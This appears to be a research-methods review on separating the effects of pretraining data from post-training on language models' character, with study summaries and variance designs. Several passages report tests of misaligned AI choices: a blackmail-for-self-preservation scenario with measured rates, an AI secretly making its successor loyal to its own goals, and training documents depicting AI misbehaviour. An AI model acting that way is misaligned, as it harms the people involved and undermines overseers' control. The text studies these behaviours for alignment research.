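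According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), researchers can treat items, equivalent wordings and repeated answers as random samples and average over them. For choices such as the scoring method, they should instead repeat the analysis under each reasonable option and report how the result changes. A paraphrase that adds a new criterion doesn't count as an equivalent wording, because it tests something else.

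### Measurement bias that favours one base

Noise raises the measured gap in some repetitions and lowers it in others, so averaging reduces its effect. Measurement bias shifts the gap in the same direction every time, so a larger study narrows the error bar without correcting the estimate.

Two hypothetical assistants both give in to a user 90% of the time when they understand the test. Assistant A understands every item, but Assistant B fails to parse the answer format on a fifth of them and picks an option at random. B's measured rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, so B looks 8 points less sycophantic than A. If the shared rate were 20%, B would score 26% and look more sycophantic than A. Adding items, responses or seeds would not correct either result, and both differences would pass a careful significance test.

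Changing the format of a questionnaire can also move models' scores in opposite directions. Schelb and colleagues gave three models a 21-question depression inventory, then reversed the order of the options and converted the answers back to the original scale. The scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama fell significantly, enough to change the severity category, while Qwen's rose slightly. Llama's apparent lead over Qwen therefore depended partly on the order of the options. Because the order affected the models differently, asking them all the same questions didn't cancel the effect. Averaging over both orders would remove the effect of a simple preference for one end of the list, but not that of a general difficulty with numbered scales.

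Huang and Cai's sycophancy study includes several checks for this kind of bias. They used the neutral remark as a control, gave every checkpoint questions with known answers, and flagged the checkpoints that failed. They presented the two possible verdicts in both orders and averaged the results. They compared which questions the released assistants gave way on only if each assistant's pattern was similar under both orders. At selected checkpoints, they also compared the probabilities with replies the model wrote. Someone comparing bases could run the same checks on each assistant before measuring the difference between them, and leave out any trait on which an assistant fails.

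## Experiments that change only the pretraining data

Some teams avoid most of the confounds of comparing released base models by starting from one checkpoint or one training setup, changing only the pretraining text, and giving every version the same post-training.

### Six branches of one OLMo checkpoint

Lu and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B from early in pretraining, after about 49 billion tokens, and continued it as six branches, which are models that share a checkpoint and then train on different data. Each branch trained on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen, from a single kind of source:

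- educational web pages
- web pages chosen with a different quality filter, from a corpus called DCLM
- discussions of how AI should behave, including developers' guidelines and surveys of values
- safety text, made of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

Every branch then received the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including some that taught it to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The team measured how often each model refused harmful requests from three benchmarks across three seeds, leaving out test prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

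After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of the requests and the safety branch 88.2%. The two also scored within about a point of each other on capability and instruction following. DPO then removed much of the refusal from both, but by different amounts. The table shows how many percentage points each model's refusal rate fell, including a version trained without the extra 500 million tokens.

| Benchmark | No extra text | Web text | Safety text |
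|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety branch went from refusing slightly less often than the web branch to refusing more often (64% against 57%). XSTest accounts for about two-thirds of the 8.2-point difference between the two branches' drops in refusal rate. The preference pairs were meant to teach helpfulness, so the loss of refusal was a side effect.

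The branches probably did differ slightly after SFT. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between the safety branch and any other, but they had only three seeds, and the p-value for safety against web was 0.07. Their joint test of all six branches gave an F statistic of 3.3, just above the usual 5% threshold of 3.11 for that many runs. The safety branch started lower, however, so a head start can't explain the result.

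The safety branch kept a general tendency to refuse. It also refused more harmless requests than the web branch, and a harmful-content classifier found at most a weak difference between the two branches' answers.

The other four branches give only partial evidence about which text matters. The DCLM and mathematics branches gained no protection. The discussions of AI behaviour gave no consistent protection even though they contained more stock refusal phrases than the safety text, so the safety branch was probably not just repeating phrases it had seen. The synthetic educational branch is harder to explain, because its text had little to do with safety, yet after DPO its overall refusal rate was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch's. Lu and colleagues call this effect partial because it was strong on XSTest and weak on AdvBench. It suggests that a text's subject does not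 reliably predict how the text will affect later training.

### Changing the order, the algorithm and the model

Two other branches trained on the same DCLM and safety text in opposite orders. Refusal fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three benchmarks in the branch that trained on the safety text last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points in the branch that trained on it first. The average gap is 15 points, larger than the gap between the web and safety branches. Two base models trained on the same text could therefore respond quite differently to the same recipe because the text was ordered differently.

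The team also replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task in which the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The web and safety branches learned it about equally well, with 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. Neither task involved safety, so the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to UltraFeedback or DPO.

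With a lower DPO learning rate, both branches lost less refusal, and the safety branch still lost less than the web branch. But the safety branch had started lower, so a researcher who compared only the finished models would have seen little difference. DPO on a smaller set of human votes also produced a smaller gap, with losses of 9.1 and 6.8 points.

The result also held in a second model, Pythia-1B. The web branch fell 25.3 points from 84.3%, while the safety branch fell 10.5 points from 79.6%, so the safety branch again started lower and finished higher. The starting scores were further apart than in the first model, which makes this weaker evidence about matched models.

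### How much the timing and amount of data matter

Lu and colleagues repeated the main comparison starting from later OLMo checkpoints, keeping the extra text at 500 million tokens. After 49 billion tokens of earlier training, the safety text reduced the loss of refusal by 9.1 points. This is slightly more than the figure above because this version kept the overlapping test prompts. The reduction was 3.0 points after 504 billion tokens, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion.

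This could mean that the same text matters less when it makes up a smaller share of training, but the later checkpoints also behaved differently. At 4 trillion tokens, both branches still refused over 99% of the AdvBench requests after DPO, so there was almost no drop in refusals for the safety text to prevent. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the early checkpoint and using less of the extra text. Fifty million tokens, or 0.1% of earlier training, still had a clear effect, while 5 million had almost none.

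For comparison, Olmo 3's mid-training amounts to about 1.7% of the pretraining before it, and the Tülu data within it to only about 0.02%. If the same proportions applied, the full mid-training mix could change how the model responds to post-training, while the Tülu data alone might do little. This is a rough guide at best, because Olmo 3 is larger and the Tülu data resemble its later SFT data much more closely.

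### Documents about AI behaviour

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed text throughout pretraining, whereas Lu and colleagues changed only the last stretch. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and mid-trained on 50 billion more. One had ordinary data. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other text from the same corpus. Two more had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents describing AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

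All the models then received the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO. Each test scenario offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as an AI secretly making its successor loyal to its own goals. The team averaged the results over eight prompt formats, including both orders of the options. They also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only in mid-training or only in a final billion tokens.

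| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices before post-training (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| AI documents removed | 30.9 | 27.7 |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8 | 20.9 |
| Bad behaviour, mid-training only | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| Bad behaviour, final billion tokens | 73.5 | 42.6 |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Good behaviour, mid-training only | 6.0 | 13.8 |
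| Good behaviour, final billion tokens | 0.9 | 9.4 |

The results after post-training used a system message telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, so the two columns are not directly comparable, but the order of the models within each column still is. The model that saw bad behaviour throughout pretraining was worse than the ordinary model before post-training and much better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When the documents came only late in training, the model stayed worse than the ordinary one after post-training.

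The models that saw the documents throughout also saw about ten times as many of them, so those versions differed in more than timing. The team trained each version only once, at about $35,000 each, so the reversal could partly reflect an unusual run. The team also has no explanation for why the model that had seen bad behaviour throughout became much less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, even though it was still training on such documents.

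The large benefit from good examples is better supported. The team wrote the synthetic documents around the test scenarios, with thousands for each question, which could have inflated the result. But misaligned choices after post-training also fell from 31.3% to 7.1% on 1,503 other questions for which the team wrote no documents. The improvement was fairly narrow. The models scored much the same on the five main personality traits, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as narcissism.

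The comparison is not fully controlled. The ordinary model came from an earlier project's pretraining run, and adding documents to the other runs changed the order of their data. The model with good examples throughout also scored lower on some benchmarks, such as 74% against 85% on easy science questions. These differences are small compared with a 24-point effect, but would matter more if the effect were only a few points.

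### An assistant's comments from the start of pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) put the character they wanted directly into the training text. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and harm. A language model then added comments, in the voice of an assistant with those values, to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training mix.

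The team trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. One had no comments in its data, one didn't learn from harmful documents, and the other three had comments throughout, only near the end, or both. Document order and batch contents were the same for the versions with comments throughout and the version without comments. All five then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's answers followed the same constitution.

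Before SFT, the comments made little difference. On a test with four possible actions, only one of which fitted the constitution, the model with comments throughout chose correctly 52.1% of the time and the model without them 49.3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After SFT, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. On separate moral dilemmas, the model with comments chose risky actions such as deception less often, and this advantage grew from 2.8 points before SFT to 18.2 after.

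The prompts also changed, from plain text before SFT to a chat format afterwards. That could have inflated the growth, because a special assistant marker came before every comment in pretraining and the plain-text test left it out. However, when Minder and colleagues tested the finished models with ordinary "User" and "Assistant" labels, the models with comments throughout kept their lead. So SFT seems to have brought out a difference that was mostly hidden in the base models.

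A further experiment supports this. The answers in the SFT data cite articles of the constitution by number. The team removed every example that cited a particular article, ran SFT on the rest, and checked whether each model still cited it. Averaged over five articles, the model that had seen comments throughout pretraining cited the removed article 21% as often as it did after SFT on all the examples. The model without comments never cited it, so in this case the information must have come from pretraining.

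The effect also depended on the SFT data, so the base and the post-training recipe interacted. When the team used the same prompts with their original answers, which did not express the constitution, the comments gave almost no special advantage in the dilemmas.

Comments near the end of pretraining did not improve choices in the dilemmas, but protected against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) at least as well as comments throughout. That fits Lu and colleagues' finding that late data affects refusal. It fits less well with Tice and colleagues' results, where late documents strongly affected choices in AI scenarios, but those documents described the kinds of choices in the test, while the comments were reactions to ordinary web pages. The final phase of the late-comments version also lasted about 73,000 steps instead of 25,000, so the comparison doesn't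 isolate timing.

As with Tice and colleagues' models, there was only one pretraining run per version, and the reported error bars leave out variation between runs.

### Transferring a data effect to a finished assistant

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* adds a controlled comparison on a larger model. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base further on a mix of web text and synthetic documents about an AI that cares strongly about animal welfare. They trained a control model on web text alone, replacing each synthetic document with a passage of the same length. Both models then received the same post-training on 200,000 examples, and the team repeated the comparison with two seeds. A judge scored how clearly the finished assistants showed concern for animal welfare, from 0 to 100. The model trained on the synthetic documents scored 46, and the control scored 29.

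The main purpose of that work was to test a shortcut called grafting. Repeating post-training for every change in pretraining data is expensive, so the team calculated how the documents had changed the base model's weights and added that change to the finished control assistant:

grafted weights = finished control + (base with documents − base without documents).

The grafted assistant scored 72, while the model that was trained on the documents and then post-trained scored 46. Grafting skips any effect post-training would have had on the new value, so it can greatly overstate how much of a data effect would remain in an ordinary assistant.

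The same problem appeared in a model with 120 billion parameters. Cho, Tice and colleagues had released versions of Nvidia's Nemotron Super with and without mid-training on documents about a constitution. In a test where an AI can blackmail someone to protect itself, the version trained on the documents chose blackmail 0% of the time before SFT, compared with 19% for the control. After SFT the rates were 31.5% and 37%, and after reinforcement learning they were 32.5% and 45%. Adding the weight change from mid-training after SFT instead reduced the blackmail rate to 1.2%.

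### Matched models can respond differently to later training

The Nemotron gap shrank from 19 points to 5.5 after SFT and then grew to 12.5. With 400 test conversations per model, the 5.5-point gap is within the range of sampling error, so someone who stopped at SFT might have called the two models equivalent. The 12.5-point gap is too large for sampling error to explain, though a repeated training run could still give a different result.

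Lu and colleagues' experiment is a clearer example of the same point, because their models had similar results on every standard check after SFT. DPO also changed the weights of both branches by the same amount, about 0.17% of their size, in the one seed the team examined. Even so, its effect on refusal differed between the branches.

A refusal rate may not reflect how firmly a model refuses. Lu and colleagues had the models always pick the most likely next token, so a model that strongly favours refusing and one that barely favours it would both count as refusing. In an invented example, model A's log-odds of refusing a set of requests are 3 and model B's are 1, so both refuse every request. If DPO lowers the log-odds by 1.5 in both models, A still refuses them all and B refuses none. The team looked for a difference along an internal direction associated with refusal but found no clear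 one, so this explanation remains a guess.

In cross-base studies, matching models before post-training, or halfway through it, doesn't rule out an effect of pretraining. A ranking of base models can also be a poor predictor of how the finished assistants will compare. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the base that made the most misaligned choices of the four main versions became the second least misaligned after post-training.

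### Chosen data and ordinary data

These experiments show that pretraining text can affect character when models share a post-training recipe. They don't show how much of the difference between, say, Llama and Gemma comes from pretraining text, because the researchers chose data they expected to have an effect.

Suppose the documents about well-behaved AI lower misaligned choices by 24 points, as they did after post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and a fraction q of released bases contain them. If nothing else changes the effect, they add

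q(1 − q) · 24²

to the variance between bases. If half the bases contain the documents, that is a standard deviation of 12 points. If one in twenty does, it is about 5 points, and if none or all of them do, it is zero. The effect of the documents is the same in each case, but their contribution to pretraining's share is completely different.

Comparisons with more ordinary text gave smaller or less consistent effects. Removing almost all discussion of AI lowered misaligned choices after post-training by about 6 points, a quarter of the effect of adding good examples. Changing the quality filter on the web text did not protect refusal in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Differences between real corpora could still matter more than these results suggest, because developers' choices affect trillions of tokens and may differ in languages, sources and the amount of synthetic text at once.

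Other differences between models can also be as large as the effect of the chosen documents. Llama 2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, three released assistants with about 7 billion parameters each, were trained without Tice and colleagues' documents and made misaligned choices 19%, 8% and 13% of the time on the same test. These figures include the effects of the developers' own post-training, but they show that one should not expect the ordinary model's 34% from every base that lacks the documents.

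### Small models and short training

Most of the controlled models are far smaller than leading assistants and were trained on much less text. Lu and colleagues' models scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options. They could still learn to refuse, but their behaviour is weak evidence about traits that require understanding a complicated situation. Tice and colleagues and Minder and colleagues used larger models but mostly measured choices between written options, which may differ from what an assistant does in a long conversation.

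The post-training was also short or incomplete by current standards. Neither of those two teams used reinforcement learning in the shared recipe, and Lu and colleagues used it only for narrow arithmetic tasks. More post-training might remove the effects of pretraining, as it partly did with Nemotron, or reveal hidden differences.

Scaling up could strengthen or weaken the effects of changes to the pretraining data. The benefit of Lu and colleagues' safety text almost disappeared at later checkpoints, while the advantage of Minder and colleagues' comments in the dilemmas grew from 2.2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 18.2 points in the larger model. This may be partly because the comments kept roughly the same share of the training text as it grew, while the safety text stayed at 500 million tokens. Minder and colleagues changed model size and training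 length together, so it isn't clear which made the comments more effective.

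## A design that could isolate pretraining's share

Estimating pretraining's share takes a sample of bases, a sample of recipes and enough repeated runs to separate their effects from noise.

### A model of the scores

Suppose a study trains every base with every recipe and scores each finished assistant for one trait. A standard statistical model splits each score into parts:

score = mean + base + recipe + base × recipe + training run + measurement error.

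The mean is taken over all the assistants. The base term is how far one base's average across all recipes lies above or below that mean, and the recipe term is the same difference for one recipe across all bases. The base × recipe term, or interaction, is whatever a particular pairing adds beyond those two effects. The last two terms cover chance differences between repeated training runs and between repeated tests.

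In a balanced crossed design, the variances of these terms add up to the total variance. Pretraining's share is then

share = V_base / (V_base + V_recipe + V_interaction + V_run + V_error).

If the variances were, to use invented numbers, 4, 9, 3, 2 and 2, in that order, the total would be 20. The base would account for 4/20, or 20%, and the recipe for 45%. The interaction would account for another 15%, which belongs to neither alone. Crediting it to the base would raise the base's share to 7/20, or 35%.

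Both figures are legitimate, and a study should report both. If every assistant had the same base, the variance would fall by 20% on average. If every assistant instead had the same recipe, and there were no noise, 35% of the variance would remain.

A study with a single shared recipe cannot produce either figure. With the same invented variances, it would find that the base, including the interaction, accounts for (4 + 3) / (4 + 3 + 2 + 2), or 64%. This is correct for assistants trained with that recipe, but it is more than three times the share across all the recipes.

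The base term measures the effect of pretraining data only if the bases differ in nothing else. Even then, two models pretrained on the same corpus will differ somewhat by chance. A study that repeats its pretraining runs can split V_base into a part due to the corpus and a part due to the run, and only the corpus part counts toward pretraining's share.

### The base as the unit of replication

The share is specific to the bases and recipes in the study. With the same bases but more similar recipes (a variance of 1 instead of 9), the base's share would have been 33% instead of 20%.

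To draw conclusions about base models in general, researchers have to treat the base model as a random factor. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a paper on human reasoning, describes a random factor as one whose levels are treated as a sample from a larger population. The precision of the result then depends on how many base models the study samples, and adding prompts cannot make up for having too few.

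*Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments that play recorded calls to primates, describes a similar problem. If researchers test 40 animals with one recording of each of two call types, they can draw conclusions about those two recordings but not about the call types, because the animals might be responding to some odd feature of either recording. Likewise, a study of two bases with 10,000 prompts can show that these two bases lead to different assistants, but it provides almost no evidence about how much bases differ in general.

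A small sample of bases gives an imprecise estimate of the variance between them. The table shows the 95% range for the true variance as a multiple of that estimate, assuming that base effects are normally distributed and measured without error.

| Bases in the study | Lowest plausible variance | Highest plausible variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 times the estimate | About 1,000 times |
| 5 | 0.4 times | 8.3 times |
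| 10 | 0.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 25 | 0.6 times | 1.9 times |

The bases also have to be independent, so two sizes from one family add less information than two bases from different developers.

Psychologists meet the same issue when they test samples of people on samples of questions. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication often needs more stimuli as well as more participants. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, the common shortcut of running one analysis across participants and another across stimuli fails to keep false positives at the intended rate, and a single analysis has to include both kinds of variation. In a cross-base study, that means one statistical model that includes bases, recipes and prompts.

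The design also needs a sample of recipes. Two are enough to detect an interaction but far too few to estimate V_recipe, which is part of the denominator of the corpus's share. A study with only two recipes should report the corpus's share separately under each one and not give a figure for recipes in general.

### A study with 75 bases and one recipe

Pretraining one model on several corpora was too expensive for Itzhak and colleagues, but other researchers have already done most of this work at a billion parameters. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes with three seeds each, and released all 1,050. They used a fixed rule to set the batch size and learning rate at each size. The largest models have about a billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The team completed all three runs only at that size, and stopped most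 repeat runs of the smaller models after a quarter of the training budget.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the 75 largest models the same SFT and DPO, based on the Tülu 3 recipe, using two post-training seeds per model. They then sampled 20 responses from each of the 150 assistants to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often the assistant failed to refuse.

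The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. Even with 25 corpora, the estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the corpus runs from 12% to 70%. The figures also depend heavily on the measurement:

| Measurement | Corpus | Pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts, main judge | 49% | 32% |
| Jailbreak prompts, second judge | 23% | 49% |
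| Harmless prompts, main judge | 12% | 72% |

The same 150 assistants give a corpus share of about a half or about an eighth, depending on whether the prompts are harmful. The two judges' intervals overlap, so the difference between the judges may be partly chance.

The corpus had even less effect on which prompts an assistant failed on. After a correction for sampling noise, the prompt-by-prompt failure rates of two assistants from the same base correlated at 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for assistants from two bases pretrained on the same corpus, and 0.779 when the corpora differed. Most of the drop came from changing the pretraining run.

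Chang and colleagues estimate standard deviations of 3.5 percentage points for the corpus, 2.7 for the pretraining run and 2.1 for the post-training seed. They used a single post-training recipe, so the corpus and run figures include any interactions with that recipe, and the total variance excludes differences between recipes. If varying the recipe added a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure), the corpus's share of the variance would fall from about half to a quarter.

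By the same reasoning as the earlier standard-error formula, these estimates also suggest that adding bases helps more than adding post-training seeds. With one assistant per corpus, the standard error of that corpus's average is 3.44 points, about as large as the differences between corpora. With one assistant from each of three bases per corpus, it falls to 1.99. Two bases with one seed each give a lower standard error (2.43) than one base with four seeds (2.93), although the intervals overlap. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 12 bases with one seed each, and with fewer than eight bases no number of post-training seeds would be enough.

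Giving two bases the same random seed does not remove this noise. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order, on their own hardware. Assistants from the three models correlated with one another at 0.844 on average. That is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that corpus than to the 0.985 for assistants from the same base. This test covers one corpus and one kind of prompt, but it suggests that controlled runs on two corpora will differ by chance even when the seed and document order match.

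### The strict design, step by step

A study that isolates the effect of pretraining data needs to do the following:

1. Choose corpora as a sample from a stated population. DataDecide mostly represents choices among English web corpora, and many of its 25 are filtered or mixed versions of others, so they vary less than the number suggests. A claim about the corpora of leading developers would need more varied ones.
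2. Pretrain at least two models on each corpus. Without repeats, the variance between corpora includes the chance differences between runs.
3. Keep the architecture, size, tokenizer, learning-rate schedule and number of tokens the same. The tokenizer should not come from just one of the corpora, because it would then suit that corpus best. Equal numbers of tokens can still cover unequal amounts of text, so the study should report both.
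4. Leave out mid-training, or make it a factor of its own by giving each base an extra copy with the same mid-training. The main corpora may also contain instruction data. DataDecide's Dolma 1.7 corpus includes Flan, and a second version leaves Flan out, which allows a direct test of what that dataset contributes.
5. Apply at least two post-training recipes that differ in kind.
6. Use one chat template with markers that are new to every base, and start their embeddings from averages of ordinary tokens.
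7. Fix the tuning rule before training starts, with a selection score that has little to do with the traits under study. Beside it, run a second arm in which every base gets identical settings.
8. Repeat each post-training run with at least two seeds.
9. Compare the assistants after several amounts of post-training, such as a quarter, half and all of the data.
10. Measure each trait in several ways, and only on assistants that pass comprehension checks in each format.

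The choice of recipes in step 5 can decide whether the study finds an interaction. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in their SFT data from 0% to 60%. At every level, the models trained on an assistant's comments throughout pretraining followed the constitution best and made the fewest risky choices in moral dilemmas. Their advantage in the dilemmas depended on SFT answers that expressed the constitution, but someone who tested only these recipes would conclude that the benefit of the comments hardly depends on post-training. A study that compares two recipes differing only in proportions may therefore miss an interaction that it would find by comparing two styles of answer.

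Testing only the base models would take far fewer resources than steps 5 to 9, but it may give the wrong ranking. Singhal and colleagues tried to predict coding ability after SFT from measurements on base models, such as how well they predicted unseen code. These scores improved with mid-training but didn't track the results after SFT closely enough to guide decisions. They switched to short, identical SFT runs on 33 billion tokens and confirmed the main results with runs on 100 billion. Gains from the short runs generally held in the longer ones, though their size changed. A study of character could use short runs to decide which traits to test with the full procedure.

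For step 10, a wider range of test items is probably more useful than repeats of the whole test. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), differences between repeats of the whole test accounted for 0.6% of the variance in models' scores on reasoning tests. Much more came from the difficulty of the items and from particular models doing well on particular items. About a quarter remained unexplained, which probably includes random variation in single answers. Tests of character may behave differently, but a pilot study could check this with the same analysis.

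### Counting the runs

For example, a study could use 15 corpora with two pretraining runs each, a mid-trained copy of every base, two recipes, two tuning arms and two post-training seeds. For the tuned arm, the researchers would try five learning rates under each recipe on one base per corpus and its mid-trained copy.

| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15 corpora × 2 seeds | 30 |
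| Mid-training | 1 copy of each base | 30 |
| Settings search | 15 corpora × 2 mid-training conditions × 2 recipes × 5 learning rates | 300 |
| Post-training | 60 starting checkpoints × 2 recipes × 2 tuning arms × 2 seeds | 480 |

That makes 840 training runs. If the researchers test each of the 480 assistants at three points in its training, they have 1,440 checkpoints to score. Using checkpoints from partway through a run costs less than training separate, shorter runs, but if the learning rate falls during the run, those checkpoints aren't equivalent to assistants from completed shorter runs.

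Most of the runs are short. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and the 30 pretraining runs take 1.8 × 10²². If each post-training run processes 2 billion tokens, all 480 together take about a third as much. Pretraining would be expensive at 7 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues cite ten such runs that each took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, so 30 would take about 450,000 hours.

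Even this study would estimate the corpus's share only roughly. With the variances Chang and colleagues found, the standard error of the estimated corpus variance, for one recipe and one set of settings, would be about 54% of the true value. An actual variance of 12 could easily come out as 6 or 19. The standard error would be slightly larger (60%) with ten corpora and three runs each, and smaller (37%) with DataDecide's 25 corpora and three runs each. When the number of pretraining runs is limited, it's better to add corpora than to run each one a third time.

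Researchers could start with the 150 assistants that Chang and colleagues have released, testing them for sycophancy or other traits without training anything. Adding a second recipe with two seeds would take 150 more post-training runs and turn the study into a crossed design. The study would still not cover mid-training or larger models.

### Two cheaper designs

One alternative is to branch several models from a single checkpoint. Lu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model for 500 million more tokens, which takes one two-hundredth of the computation needed to pretrain it on 100 billion. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) used the same approach on a larger model, making 11 variants of Llama-3-8B by continuing its training on different parts of a public corpus, with the same amount of data for each.

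Branches share a size, a tokenizer and almost all of their training history, so they support the causal claim that adding a particular text at a particular point in training changed the assistant's character after a particular post-training recipe. Like other experiments on chosen texts, they do not measure pretraining's share. Comparing late branches also misses the effects of anything that formed before the split, such as the trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found near the start of pretraining.

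Branches from one checkpoint are not independent replications either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats a whole training run as the unit of replication, so it counts checkpoints of one run, and training restarted from them, as repeated measurements of that run. Six branches of one OLMo checkpoint therefore show only how one pretraining run responds to six texts. Branching from four or five separate runs would show whether the effect is general, and would still take little compute because DataDecide includes intermediate checkpoints.

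The other alternative is a crossed study of released bases. Combining ten bases from ten developers with three recipes and two seeds would take 60 post-training runs and no pretraining. This design could show how much of the variation in character is associated with the choice of released base, and how much that association depends on the recipe. It could not attribute the base's share to pretraining data. Ten bases are too few to adjust for size, tokenizer, age and instruction data all at once, since there would be almost as many possible explanations as bases.

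Including some bases that share a corpus, such as the four K2-Horizon models, can improve such a study. If these bases differ from each other nearly as much as bases from different developers do, the corpus probably isn't the main source of the variation.

### Does training shift every tendency equally?

If the base model and the post-training recipe don't interact, a recipe adds the same amount to every base's score, so the gaps between bases stay the same after post-training. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar assumption within single models. It studies persona effects, the changes in a model's answers when the prompt describes a different kind of person.

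Each comparison used two prompts that asked the same question, with possible answers A and B, but differed in one attribute, such as a high or low tolerance for risk. The persona effect is the difference in the log-odds of answering A:

effect = log-odds of A with the first persona − log-odds of A with the second.

The team measured 57 attributes in seven pairs of models, each pairing a base model of 7 to 9 billion parameters with a trained version of it. After training, the average size of the effects ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its level in the base. Training therefore did more than add a fixed amount to the log-odds for each question, whatever the persona, because that amount would have cancelled in the subtraction and left the effects unchanged.

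The next simplest possibility is that training multiplies every effect by the same number. A single multiplier fit the changes from DPO fairly well but those from SFT badly. In the three models with separate checkpoints for each stage, its squared error was 22% to 31% of the error from predicting no change at the DPO stage, and 63% to 97% at the SFT stage. In OLMo-3, SFT strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types. The two stages changed OLMo-3's effects by similar amounts overall, so the better fit for DPO was not merely due to smaller changes.

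Only part of this unevenness was predictable. Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate multiplier for each combination and tested the fits on new questions. Separate multipliers predicted clearly better than a single one for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, but gave no detectable benefit for Llama 3.1 or OLMo-2. Only the OLMo-3 result passed every robustness check, and its typical error fell by just 4%, from 1.054 to 1.010 in log-odds.

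The patterns also failed to transfer between models. Zhou and colleagues took the multipliers from one pair, adjusted their overall strength for another pair and compared them with a single multiplier fitted to the second pair. The transferred pattern did worse in 40 of 42 cases, significantly so in 29. Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant come from the same base, yet neither one's pattern improved predictions for the other, which suggests that the recipe shapes the pattern. However, the other pairs generally differ in both base and recipe, so these results cannot show how much of the unevenness comes from the base, the recipe or their interaction.

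Persona effects in forced choices are also not the same as an assistant's default character. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a recipe moves every trait by the same amount, or that its effect on one base model predicts its effect on another. A crossed study should fit the variance model separately for each trait and measure the base models before post-training, after SFT, and after DPO.

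Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. In the earlier example of flattering and candid replies, a shared reward narrowed the gap between two bases from 33 points to 22, which looks like an interaction. But both bases moved by the same amount in log-odds, so there is no interaction on that scale. If training had doubled the log-odds instead, there would be an interaction in log-odds too. Researchers should therefore choose the scale in advance. But if the bases' rank order reverses from one recipe to another, no order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction.

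### When the whole base is the right thing to compare

A developer might object that nobody building a product faces the question the strict design is meant to answer. Developers choose a released model, such as Qwen or Llama, and post-train it, rather than choosing a corpus, a tokenizer and a size separately. Singhal and colleagues describe how the team behind Composer 2, the coding model from the software company Cursor, selected among whole base models in this way.

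The objection is right when a developer is choosing among particular bases for a known post-training recipe. Differences in size, tokenizer and earlier instruction data are then part of the choice, so removing their effects would make the comparison less useful. Two bases can be enough, because the developer only wants to know which is better. The relevant noise comes from post-training and testing, since the pretraining runs have already happened.

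Each base should get the same tuning procedure, because a poor learning rate or a misread chat template is not part of the base, and a competent developer would fix both. The developer also has to test the recipe that the product will use, because an interaction between base and recipe could reverse the ranking under a different recipe.

The objection fails when someone wants to explain a difference or change it. If assistants built on base A are more candid than those built on base B, a developer can reasonably choose A. But the comparison gives no reason to expect that adding A's web pages to the next corpus would make assistants more candid, since the candour might come from A's size or its mid-training. Even pretraining again on A's data might not reproduce it. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, comparing one assistant from each of two corpora reversed the ranking given by the six-assistant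 averages in 23% of cases.

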